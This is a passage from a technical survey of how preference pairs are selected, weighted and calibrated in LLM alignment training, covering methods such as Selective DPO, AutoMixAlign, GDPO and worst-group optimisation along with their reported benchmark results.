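Selective DPO, a method from Gao and colleagues, ranks pairs by difficulty. It measures a pair's difficulty as its average validation loss across three models, each trained on a random half of the dataset that excludes the pair. The final model trains only on the easiest pairs, ordered from easy to hard.

The main test is AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback.

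| Model | Training | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| | Selective DPO | 28.9 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| | Selective DPO | 25.3 | 24.9 |

The gains of 16 and 10 points shrink to 12 and 7 with length control, so longer answers account for part of them. The DPO figures also come from an earlier paper. When Pang and colleagues reran the comparison with a newer judge, Selective DPO raised Mistral's win rate by less than one point. It raised Llama's from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell slightly. On a version of Llama that already followed instructions well, Selective DPO scored 1.1%, compared with 20.3% for DPO. The benefit evidently depends heavily on the starting model and settings.

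Gao and colleagues conclude that hard pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, nor did changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs into every batch so that the model never saw hard pairs alone. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on different shares of a 7,000-pair dataset. The best share rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion one. These are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per size, with a reward model as the judge, so the trend is more credible than the exact percentages.

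Deng and colleagues arrive at a similar rule from an argument about label noise. Random label errors shrink the fitted weights towards zero, just as careless raters do. Pairs with large reward gaps are less likely to have reversed labels, and training only on those pairs inflates the weights. This inflation can offset the shrinkage, but the two won't necessarily cancel.

Their method takes one gap from an external reward model and another from a small DPO model, and turns each into a rough probability that the label is right. For two sources with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the combined probability is

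$$\frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If both sources give 0.9, the result is 0.99. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.2, it is 0.69, so a pair ranks high only when both sources give it a high value. Llama-3-8B trained on the top 10% of UltraFeedback reached a win rate of 19.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.3% for the full dataset and 11.0% for a random 10%.

### Keeping only the hardest

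Qi, Xu and Jin select the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps under a model that has already had preference training. Their reasoning is that the model is least certain about these pairs and that they have larger gradients than pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. (Uncertainty alone does not make a label informative about a value, as the section on psychometrics explained.)

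On each of four datasets, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on the selected pairs had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than one trained on a random 10% of the same dataset. At such win rates the benchmark's standard error is about 1.3 points for a single model, so no single difference is strong evidence, though all four favor the selected pairs. A random 10% also beat the full dataset in three of the four cases, so part of the selected pairs' advantage over the full dataset has nothing to do with difficulty.

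### Undecided pairs and wrongly ranked pairs

A pair has a very high validation loss when the model rates the rejected answer far above the chosen one, while a gap close to zero means that the model rates the two about equally. A developer could therefore follow both rules by dropping the first kind of pair and keeping the second.

Qi, Xu and Jin rank pairs by the signed value of the gap, not its absolute value, according to a footnote in their paper. Their rule therefore selects a wrongly ranked pair with a gap of −5.5 before a pair with a gap of 0. Validation loss is $-\log\sigma$ of the same kind of signed gap, so the two methods rank pairs by essentially the same quantity but keep pairs from opposite ends of the ranking.

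Their theoretical argument assumes that gaps are zero or positive, and they do not report how many were negative. It seems likely that more than 10% were, because the reward model in the audit by Djuhera and colleagues ranked 20 to 30% of pairs against their labels in four of five datasets. If so, the selecting model ranked every selected pair against its label.

The distinction is still a good one, and Deng and colleagues tested it directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on sets of 2,000 pairs, chosen by implicit reward gap, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The table gives win rates in per cent. TL;DR is a dataset of Reddit post summaries.

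| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Largest positive gaps | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Gaps near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Most negative gaps | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |

Undecided pairs did 3 to 6 points worse than random ones, and wrongly ranked pairs did 27 to 52 points worse. Most of the harm therefore comes from pairs whose labels contradict what the model has learned from the rest of the data. Pairs with large positive gaps are also risky, since they did much worse than random pairs on the summaries.

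When Deng and colleagues trained on the wrongly ranked pairs alone, the loss fell about as fast as on the pairs with large positive gaps, but it stayed high on the undecided pairs. The model can therefore learn the most extreme wrongly ranked pairs, but training on them teaches it the opposite preference. This weakens the capacity explanation for those pairs and fits the suggestion in the first section that a pair is often hard because it is an exception in its dataset. The hardest half that Gao and colleagues removed probably contained both kinds, and capacity may matter more for the undecided pairs.

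It is unclear why wrongly ranked pairs ruined the model in one study and seem to have helped slightly in the other, since both used UltraFeedback. The reason may be the model used to select pairs. Deng and colleagues' selector had trained on a sample of the same dataset, so a negative gap meant that a pair conflicted with the dataset's own pattern. Qi, Xu and Jin used a model with a different training history, so a negative gap might mark something new. Nobody has tested this explanation. Qi, Xu and Jin's comparison with a baseline called SDPO doesn't settle the question either. They attribute SDPO to Gao and colleagues but describe a different rule, which selects for large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, and they gave it 10% of the data instead of half.

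Huang and colleagues do use the absolute gap. They subtract the language model's absolute implicit gap from the absolute gap of an external reward model, which favours pairs where the external gap is large and the implicit gap is small. Their mislabelled pair, with an external gap of 6.2 and an implicit gap of −5.5, scores only 0.7, below the dataset's average of 1.3. With a signed implicit gap, it would have scored 11.7, nearly seven times the average for that version. Training on the top 40% of pairs by the absolute rule beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 for a Llama model and by 6.2 points for a Gemma model.

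This rule is a drawback for teaching values because it also skips correctly labelled pairs that the model confidently gets wrong. If a model strongly prefers a fluent made-up answer to an admission of ignorance, the honesty pairs that would correct this preference look just like label errors.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Pang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into three parts by rating gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. AlpacaEval 2 results fell steadily as the gap shrank. In another test, they trained on 2,000 pairs whose answers had identical ratings. Llama-3-8B's win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% when both answers were good and to 7.6% when both were poor, though Mistral-7B improved slightly.

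They attribute the harm to likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen answer falls during DPO along with that of the rejected one. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how the *ratio* of the two probabilities changes. Suppose the chosen answer starts with a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one with 0.1, and training lowers them to 0.2 and 0.01. The ratio rises from 4 to 20, so the loss falls, although the model now gives the chosen answer half as often. The combined probability of the two answers has dropped from 0.5 to 0.21, and the other 0.29 has gone to answers outside the pair.

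Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, show that driving the rejected answer's probability to zero is enough to minimize the loss, regardless of the chosen answer's probability. Pairs of similar answers are especially prone to displacement, because an update that makes one answer less probable tends to do the same to the other.

One fix is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, but Cho and colleagues point out that its strength is hard to set. With common settings ($\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1 on the added loss), the added loss pushes up the chosen answer at least ten times as hard as DPO does. This ratio grows as DPO's prediction error shrinks, and the added loss can pull the model far from its starting point.

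Their own method replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and original values, so lowering the current probability to zero reduces the loss by only a limited amount. They prove that, for a single pair, a half-and-half mixture keeps the chosen answer's probability above half its original value if the loss falls at every step.

### Fine-tuning on the small rating gaps

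Pang and colleagues choose the loss for each pair according to its difficulty. They call their method MixDPO, but "difficulty routing" is a clearer name here because the unrelated preference-strength method in the previous section is also called MixDPO. They first train the model with DPO on the pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, from the largest gap to the smallest. They then use supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers from the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of UltraFeedback.

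With Llama-3-8B, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 16.8% to 36.7%, and from 9.4% to 14.4% with length control. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the score fell from DPO's 20.4% to 16.6%. With Mistral-7B, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 4.7% to 6.7%.

The Llama model's win rate depended heavily on the threshold. It was 25.5% at a rating gap of 1.0 but 2.6% at 1.5, when about half the pairs went to fine-tuning. Before any preference training, it was 10.2%. Fine-tuning on all the chosen answers in the dataset gave 1.7%. These answers come from a range of models and are often no better than what Llama-3-8B writes on its own, so imitating many of them makes the model worse.

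The benefit could come from the fine-tuning itself or merely from keeping the near-ties out of DPO. In an ablation, Pang and colleagues stopped after the DPO stage and discarded the remaining pairs. Adding the fine-tuning improved the length-controlled win rate over this baseline, but not the raw one. They note that fine-tuning counteracts the tendency of DPO models to write too much, and this may be most of its benefit.

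Their results also cast doubt on displacement as the main cause of the harm. Three modified losses designed to prevent displacement reached win rates of only 4.0 to 8.5%, and filtering out the 10% of pairs most likely to cause it gave 13.9%. All four methods scored below ordinary DPO. The modified losses may have failed for other reasons, such as the one Cho and colleagues describe, but the filter should have helped if displacement were the main problem.

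Fine-tuning also ignores the rejected answer, which is a drawback when the value is subtle. For example, the two sentences about Schrödinger's cat differ only in "superposition" and "entanglement". In DPO, the words before the difference cancel, so the comparison focuses on the differing word and what follows. Fine-tuning trains on every word of the correct sentence, so it makes "superposition" more probable at that point but doesn't single it out as the word that matters.

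A milder alternative is to keep all pairs under one loss and present the easy ones first. Li and colleagues order pairs by both prompt complexity and the clarity of the preference, and report gains for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. But Gao and colleagues found that sorted and shuffled training gave similar results once the hard pairs were removed. *DA-DPO* (2026), which aims to reduce invented details in models that describe images, found that models overfit to easy pairs. Giving those pairs less weight worked better across its benchmarks than removing 10, 25 or 50% of them.

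### What selection does to the mix of values

Nearly all these results are win rates in general conversation, which don't measure whether a model became more honest or less careful about harm. A judge of ordinary chat may not notice such changes. A few secondary results give some indication of whether they occurred.

Gao and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mistral-7B solved 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Some of that drop occurred because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the scoring program rejected. But mathematics problems were also common among the pairs near the limit of what this model could learn, and keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models also scored lower with Selective DPO than with DPO, by 1 to 6 points.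 On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Selective DPO scored 1 to 2 points below DPO for three models and 3 points above it for the fourth.

Difficulty routing did not have this effect on mathematics. In Pang and colleagues' runs, Mistral-7B scored 38.5% on GSM8K with routing, 30.5% with DPO and 28.5% with Selective DPO. All their GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests they tested on only 200 problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

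Qi, Xu and Jin also trained reward models with 2 billion parameters and reported their RewardBench results for safety and reasoning separately. SHP is a large set of human preferences, and RLHFlow is a pooled dataset of 100,000 pairs. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Test | Random 10% | Smallest gaps, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Safety | 77.0 | 80.6 | 79.1 |
| | Reasoning | 55.9 | 55.3 | 56.2 |
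| Skywork | Safety | 77.8 | 84.5 | 80.1 |
| | Reasoning | 63.4 | 61.4 | 83.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Safety | 73.8 | 76.3 | 74.2 |
| | Reasoning | 68.9 | 69.0 | 70.6 |
| RLHFlow | Safety | 79.1 | 82.2 | 80.8 |
| | Reasoning | 75.6 | 69.9 | 77.2 |

Training on the selected pairs always gave higher safety scores and lower reasoning scores than training on the full dataset, with a 22-point loss on reasoning for the Skywork data. Most of that loss comes from having less data, since a random 10% of the pairs did nearly as badly. Compared with a random sample of equal size, selection still added 2 to 7 points on safety and took away up to 6 on reasoning. One rule applied to a whole dataset can therefore improve one objective and worsen another. The safety gain is surprising because a preference for hard pairs should have hurt safety if safety pairs were simply the easy ones. The paper does not report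 which kinds of pair the rule selected, so the reason is unclear.

Selecting pairs by difficulty can substantially shift a mixture. Suppose a developer pools 5,000 harmlessness pairs, 20% of them hard, with 5,000 correctness pairs, 80% of them hard. The pool then contains 5,000 easy pairs, mostly harmlessness (4,000), and 5,000 hard pairs, mostly correctness (4,000).

| Rule | Harmlessness pairs kept | Correctness pairs kept |
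|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4,000 easy, 1,000 hard | 1,000 easy, 4,000 hard |
| Easiest half of the pool | 4,000 easy | 1,000 easy |
| Hardest half of the pool | 1,000 hard | 4,000 hard |
| Easiest half of each dataset | 2,500 easy | 1,000 easy, 1,500 hard |

Keeping only the easiest half of the pool turns an even mixture into four harmlessness pairs for every correctness pair, though nobody decided that harmlessness should count for more. Keeping more of the pool reduces the shift. If all hard pairs are equally likely to be kept, the ratio falls to two to one when 64% of the pool is kept, the best share for the smallest Qwen model, and to 1.3 to one at 81%, the best share for the largest. Difficulty routing would keep all the prompts, but if it treated these same pairs as hard, the model would learn harmlessness mostly from comparisons and correctness mostly by imitation.

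Applying the threshold within each dataset keeps the numbers of pairs equal, but it removes every hard harmlessness pair and the hardest 2,500 correctness pairs. Those pairs may be the ones that define the value. Easy harmlessness pairs teach a model to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, but it needs harder ones to learn that "How do I kill a Python process?" deserves an answer. Discarding the hard pairs would be right if they were mostly label errors, but a difficulty score can't distinguish mislabeled pairs from informative ones.

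Filtering by validation loss is also risky when a dataset mixes objectives, because the models that compute the loss have trained on the same pool. If most pairs favor compliance and a small share favor refusal, at least a small model may rank many of the refusal pairs wrongly. Dropping the pairs with the highest loss could then remove much of the refusal data. The same could happen to the preferences of a minority of raters.

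Developers can also make the pairs easier instead of dropping prompts. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Japanese models whose developers sampled four answers to each prompt, had an AI judge score them, and paired the best with the worst. The judge used different instructions for helpfulness and safety, so the same score difference may not indicate an equally clear preference in both. The developers also excluded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning to prefer a certain length. A refusal is often much shorter than the harmful answer it replaces, so this filter could remove safety pairs more often than others.

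## Does giving the hard objective more weight restore the balance?

Removing pairs by difficulty can accidentally change the balance between values, but a developer can also change it deliberately by giving more weight to whichever objective the model has learned worst. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoMixAlign*, using DPO on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. In one experiment they combined UltraFeedback, for helpfulness, with SafeRLHF, for harmlessness. In the table, IFEval measures how often answers follow precise instructions, and Toxigen gives the percentage of answers that are not toxic.

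| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Toxigen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.30 | 8.64 | 51.60 | 31.85 |
| UltraFeedback only | 42.51 | 17.59 | 36.10 | 32.07 |
| SafeRLHF only | 29.02 | 6.66 | 100.00 | 45.23 |
| All pairs pooled | 41.22 | 6.90 | 99.99 | 49.37 |
| Equal sampling from both | 44.18 | 15.51 | 99.93 | 53.21 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 44.55 | 16.21 | 99.74 | 53.50 |
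| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 44.55 | 16.88 | 99.99 | 53.81 |

Ordinary DPO on the pooled pairs made the model almost perfectly harmless by this measure, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 6.90%, below the starting model's 8.64%. Drawing equally from the two datasets raised the win rate to 15.51% with almost no loss of harmlessness. Most of the drop in win rate therefore came from how many pairs each dataset contributed (SafeRLHF was presumably the larger one), not from an easy objective crowding out a hard one. AutoMixAlign's win rate was only 0.7 to 1.4 points higher than equal sampling's.

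### Comparing each objective with a specialist

AutoMixAlign works in four steps:

1. Train a specialist on each dataset alone, using DPO.
2. Record the specialist's loss on every pair in its dataset.
3. Train the final model on all the datasets. For each pair, subtract the specialist's loss from the model's current loss, and count a negative result as zero. The result is the pair's excess loss.
4. After each batch, increase the weight of the datasets with the highest average excess loss.

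In the reweighting version, each batch draws equally from all datasets, and the weights multiply their losses. In the resampling version, the weights are the chances of drawing a pair from each dataset. Both versions aim to minimize the largest average excess loss,

$$\min_\theta \max_i \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{z \in D_i} \max\{\mathcal{L}(\theta, z) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_i, z),\, 0\}$$

where $D_i$ is a dataset, $z$ a pair in it, $\theta_i$ the specialist for that dataset and $\theta$ the final model.

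A simpler method would give more weight to the dataset with the higher raw loss, but some datasets have a high loss however well a model learns them. In the section on scales, raters choose the better answer 95% of the time for harmlessness and 65% for correctness. A model that has learned these probabilities exactly still has an average loss of 0.20 on the harmlessness dataset and 0.65 on the correctness dataset. Before training, the DPO loss is 0.69 on both. Once the harmlessness loss fell below 0.65, this method would favour correctness for the rest of training, although training can reduce the correctness loss by only 0.05. Excess loss is fairer because it subtracts the part of the loss that even a specialist could not remove.

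AutoMixAlign treats an objective as hard when its excess loss is large, meaning the model is far behind its specialist. Early in training, that can be the obvious objective rather than the subtle one. If both specialists have learned the raters' probabilities exactly, the average excess loss starts at 0.61 for harmlessness and 0.17 for correctness. If the model learns only harmlessness at first, correctness will have the larger excess loss only after the model gives the better answer in harmlessness pairs a probability of about 79%.

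### Where the gain comes from

The benefit was larger when Corrado and colleagues used Chatbot Arena conversations for helpfulness and CodeUltraFeedback for programming. The starting model averaged 36.08 across two helpfulness tests and two coding tests. Pooling the datasets lowered this to 35.14. Equal sampling also lowered it, to 35.47, so unequal dataset sizes can't be the main problem. Reweighting raised the average to 41.75 and resampling raised it to 40.19. Averaging the parameters of the two specialist models, with three quarters of the weight on the Chatbot Arena model, gave 40.43 without further training.

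The pooled model did worst on coding. It solved 37.77% of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, compared with 49.90% for the starting model and 44.60% for the Chatbot Arena specialist. Giving the coding pairs too little weight can't explain this result, because the pooled model scored lower than a model that had no training on them.

Corrado and colleagues point to overfitting in a third experiment, which added SafeRLHF to this mixture. In one variant, they let the model keep training on pairs it had already learned as well as the specialist had. Within half an epoch, the model fitted the coding pairs more closely than the coding specialist did, and it finished with a lower MBPP score than it started with. The model had therefore overfitted the objective that suffered rather than neglected it.

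The table shows what each part of the method contributed in this third experiment, averaged over five tests. "Clipped" means a pair stops affecting the model once its excess loss is zero.

| Weights | Full loss | Clipped loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and fixed | 44.96 | 52.05 and 52.61 |
| Adaptive, resampling | 51.42 | 53.18 |
| Adaptive, reweighting | 52.61 | 54.38 |

Clipping alone and adaptive weights alone each raised the average by 6 to 8 points, but combining them added only 1 to 2 more. The two seem to solve largely the same problem, perhaps because both reduce training on the coding pairs once the model has learned them. Ordinary pooling, the common practice, scored 50.95, and the full method scored 2.2 to 3.4 points higher.

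Even these differences are uncertain, because there was only one model per method. The two runs with equal weights and clipping used almost the same procedure, yet one scored 13.90 on AlpacaEval and the other 9.69.

Training all the specialists takes as many updates as one run on the pooled data, so the whole method takes about as much compute as two DPO runs, however many datasets there are. That is less than testing a long list of fixed mixtures. When there are many small datasets, resampling can make better use of the updates than reweighting. With 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs and ten copies of a 250-pair coding set, reweighting used only about 1,136 SafeRLHF pairs per epoch and never exceeded 90% on Toxigen, while resampling quickly reached almost 100%.

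### Several rewards for the same answer

In reinforcement learning, several rewards often apply to the same answer, so objectives compete more directly than when each has its own dataset. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

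Developers usually add up the rewards before normalizing them, which loses information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, gives an example with two answers and two objectives worth one point each. If one answer gets no points, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other gets one point or two. GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, so the two-point case gives −1.41 and 1.41. Separate normalization also keeps a reward with a wide numerical range from outweighing one with a narrow range.

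Giving the hard objective more weight does not stop models from learning the easy one first. Liu and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps with both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered with GDPO, but with GRPO it started to fall again after about 400 steps.

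In a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased the share.

With GRPO, part of the reason is that dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the weights. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, only the length reward varies within the group, so a length weight of 0.25 has the same effect as a weight of 1. GDPO prevents this by normalizing each reward separately before applying the weights. But separate normalization also gives an objective that is almost always met a strong influence wherever it still varies. If 15 of 16 answers are short enough, the remaining one gets a length advantage of −3.75 before weighting.

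Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. A short wrong answer then gets no reward, so the model no longer learns to be brief from problems it always gets wrong. With GDPO, the ordinary length reward had lowered accuracy on AIME from 55.4% before training to 53.1%, while the conditional reward raised it to 57.7%. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% with the ordinary reward to 12.3% with the conditional one, still far below the 85.6% before training. On four other tests, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. Lowering the weight of the conditional reward steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as expected.

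The result shows that uneven difficulty between objectives can override the weights a developer chooses. It is not direct evidence about human comparisons, because simple rules computed both rewards, with no raters or disputed labels. The remedy also requires the developer to decide which objective comes first. That decision is easy for length, because a short wrong answer is useless. The remedy would not suit harmlessness, since refusing a dangerous request is right even though it doesn't help the user.

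Which reward is easy also depends on the setup. In a run on calling external tools, *SAW* (2026) found that the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that separate normalization still weights objectives implicitly, so gradients from conflicting objectives can still interfere. Separate normalization does seem to help with helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026), it improved the range of trade-offs between the two in all four models tested, though its effects on other objectives were mixed.

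*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of an objective as its average reward approaches the maximum. If the length reward is at 95% of its maximum and correctness is at 40%, the simplest version multiplies their weights by 0.05 and 0.60. In mathematics, this gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, each based on single training runs. The method treats the distance to a perfect score as room for improvement, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. A model that solves 40% of the problems may already be close to its limit, and unlike AutoMixAlign, this method has no specialist model for comparison.

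A larger experiment gives reason to doubt small gains from adaptive weights. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on separate mathematics, logic and science problems, with 12 random seeds per method. It compared a fixed equal mixture with three adaptive ones, including one that drew more problems from the subjects with the lowest rewards. None of the adaptive mixtures was reliably better than the equal one. The mixtures' average scores were within 0.61 points of each other, while reinforcement learning with uniform sampling had raised the model's score by 7.76 points.

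An adaptive method can also look better or worse depending on which objectives the tests cover. In a comparison of nine training methods, the ranking on six mostly mathematical tests correlated negatively (−0.33) with the ranking on a balanced set of twelve.

### Training for the worst-served group

The same idea can protect groups of people whose preferences a model learns poorly. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the highest average loss of any group. Groups with a high accumulated loss get more weight, and the prompt includes the group's name so that the model can learn different preferences for each one. (The method's abbreviation is also GRPO, but it is unrelated to the algorithm above.)

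Their simulations tested group size and difficulty separately. When two groups differed only in size, giving each the same total weight helped, and worst-group training did somewhat better. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, equal total weights changed nothing, while worst-group training still reduced the highest loss and the largest error in choosing the best answer. The models were small, linear and trained on 300 pairs, but the results show that correcting for dataset size cannot correct for difficulty.

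Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The chosen answer was the most common one in a country, and the rejected answer was a random other option. Over five runs, worst-group training lowered the highest loss among the countries and raised the lowest accuracy, compared with ordinary training. It gave extra weight to the two countries where the model had done worst before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so a shortage of examples can't explain why the model found it hard.

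Focusing on the worst group can lower average performance, and the researchers offer a setting that controls this tradeoff. They also say the method has no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, October 2026) applies worst-case training to trade-offs between values. Lee and colleagues train one model to follow weights stated in the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Earlier methods draw the training weights from a fixed distribution, but none of the three fixed distributions they tried worked well for every pair of values. The one concentrated on nearly even weights was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

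Their method, MAESTRO, therefore shifts the distribution during training towards the weights on which the model currently scores lowest. To make the scores comparable, it ranks each reward within a batch instead of using its raw size. MAESTRO covered the largest area of trade-offs for all three pairs of objectives tested. Training on one pair took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for eleven separate models with fixed weights.

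The hard cases here are trade-offs that the model handles badly, not preference pairs that are difficult to judge. The rewards come from existing reward models, so if one of these has barely learned a subtle value, training on more trade-offs that involve that value won't help. Lee and colleagues also let whoever writes the prompt choose the weights, so their method provides a range of balances without establishing which one is right.

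### Does extra weight amplify bad labels?

An objective can have a high loss because the model has learned it poorly, or because its labels are unreliable. In the second case, giving it more weight makes the model worse. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with images that each contained two handwritten digits, replacing a growing share of one digit's labels with random ones. A method that sets weights by raw loss gave that digit more and more weight, and accuracy on the other digit fell. In extreme cases, the digit with correct labels got no weight.

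The paper's own method sets the weights using excess loss, which it estimates from the model's gradients without training specialists. It gave most of the weight to the digit with correct labels and kept accuracy on that digit nearly constant. Fixed equal weights did almost as well on the digits, but clearly worse on a harder set of photographs and drawings. A competing method chose its weights using a correctly labelled validation set, but this did not solve the problem because the training labels were still wrong.

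These were image tasks with random errors, but preference labels can be wrong in a consistent way. If annotators regularly prefer fluent false answers to clumsy true ones, a specialist can learn that pattern and reach a low loss. The bad labels then look like something the final model still has to learn.

Random labeling errors can also raise a pair's excess loss if the specialist memorizes the wrong label, because its own loss on that pair is then low. Corrado and colleagues run this risk because they measure each specialist's loss on the same pairs it trained on for up to three epochs. Measuring the loss on pairs the specialist has not seen, as Gao and colleagues do to rank pairs by difficulty, would reduce the risk.

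Disputed labels have the opposite problem. If raters split 55 to 45 and the specialist learns exactly that split, the average excess loss starts at only 0.05, compared with 0.61 for the obvious harmlessness pairs. This keeps disagreement from dominating training, but it gives a contested value very little weight. If the split comes from two groups with settled but opposite views, training one specialist on their pooled labels makes the split indistinguishable from random error. When the developer knows which group each label came from, they can train a specialist for each group, and a model can then learn both sets of preferences.

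## How could datasets be calibrated before they are mixed?

Adaptive weights respond to an imbalance after training has begun. A developer could instead measure the datasets beforehand and correct the differences that don't reflect what people value. The seven steps below are a proposed way to do this. Researchers have tested many of the parts separately, but nobody has validated the whole procedure.

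In a hypothetical example, a developer has 5,000 harmlessness pairs and 5,000 correctness pairs. A different group of raters labeled each set, with one label per pair. The better answer in each pair is either three grades higher on a written scale (an easy pair) or one grade higher (a hard pair). The harmlessness data has 4,000 easy pairs and 1,000 hard ones, and the correctness data has 1,000 easy and 4,000 hard.

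### Step 1: Decide what each objective should be worth

Before looking at any labels, the developer writes down how much each value should count relative to the others. In the example, one grade of harmlessness should count as much as one grade of correctness. It helps to add a few dozen concrete cases where the values conflict, each with its intended outcome, because grading harm requires judgement.

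Calibration lets the developer decide how much influence each objective has, instead of leaving it to how obvious the training pairs happen to be. The objectives need not have equal influence. If a developer wants harmlessness to count double, the model should end up favouring it two to one. Votes can show how much of one objective raters would trade for another, but not whether the developer should adopt the same rate.

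### Step 2: Collect votes that link the datasets

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) suggests estimating a dataset's noise by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of it. In the example, that means 250 pairs from each dataset, with five votes per pair (2,500 votes across the datasets). The developer also adds 40 anchor pairs, half about each objective, and collects 50 votes per pair from each group of raters (4,000 votes). Another 100 cross-objective pairs, in which one answer is more harmless and the other more correct, get ten votes each (1,000 votes).

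Existing datasets seldom allow this analysis without new labels, partly because rater identities are not reliably available, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes. A dataset that Kaufmann and colleagues used comes closer because each pair has labels from two experts and two crowdworkers, with separate judgements of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

Calibration adds proportionally less to the cost of labelling large datasets, because the number of votes depends on the precision the developer needs and not on the size of the datasets. The 7,500 new votes cost $3,750 at an assumed 50 cents each, and they are three quarters as many as the 10,000 labels the developer started with. With 100,000 pairs per dataset, the same 7,500 votes would add less than 4% to the number of labels.

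Choosing comparisons adaptively can further reduce the number needed. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that a method based on information gain did best on a limited budget. The 5% sample should still be random, since adaptive pairing can make judges look more reliable than they are.

### Step 3: Fit one model to all the votes

The developer then fits a single comparison model with a discrimination $a_g$ for each group of raters:

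$$P = \sigma\big(a_g\,(w_H h + w_C c)\big)$$

Here $h$ and $c$ are the differences between the two answers in grades of harmlessness and correctness, and $w_H$ and $w_C$ are the values of one grade. Setting $a_g$ to 1 for the harmlessness raters fixes the scale. Suppose the repeated votes look like this:

| Pairs | Difference in grades | Raters who choose the better answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
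| Harmlessness, easy | 3 | 97% | 3.6 |
| Harmlessness, hard | 1 | 77% | 1.2 |
| Correctness, easy | 3 | 86% | 1.8 |
| Correctness, hard | 1 | 65% | 0.6 |

A grade of correctness is worth the same as a grade of harmlessness after adjusting for how well the raters discriminate. Before the adjustment, the estimates are 1.2 for harmlessness and 0.6 for correctness. On anchor pairs that differ by two grades, however, the average gap is 2.4 for the harmlessness raters and 1.2 for the correctness raters. The correctness raters therefore have a discrimination of 0.5 relative to the harmlessness raters, with a standard error of about 0.03, and the adjusted value of a grade of correctness is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2.

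The cross-objective pairs provide a check that doesn't rely on the anchors. If raters don't split evenly between an answer that is two grades more harmless and one that is two grades more correct, an assumption is wrong.

Without the correction, a reward model that learned the gaps in the table would score the harmless answer 1.8 higher than a competing answer when each is three grades better on a different value. It would therefore predict an 86% probability that a rater prefers the harmless answer, although raters are evenly divided.

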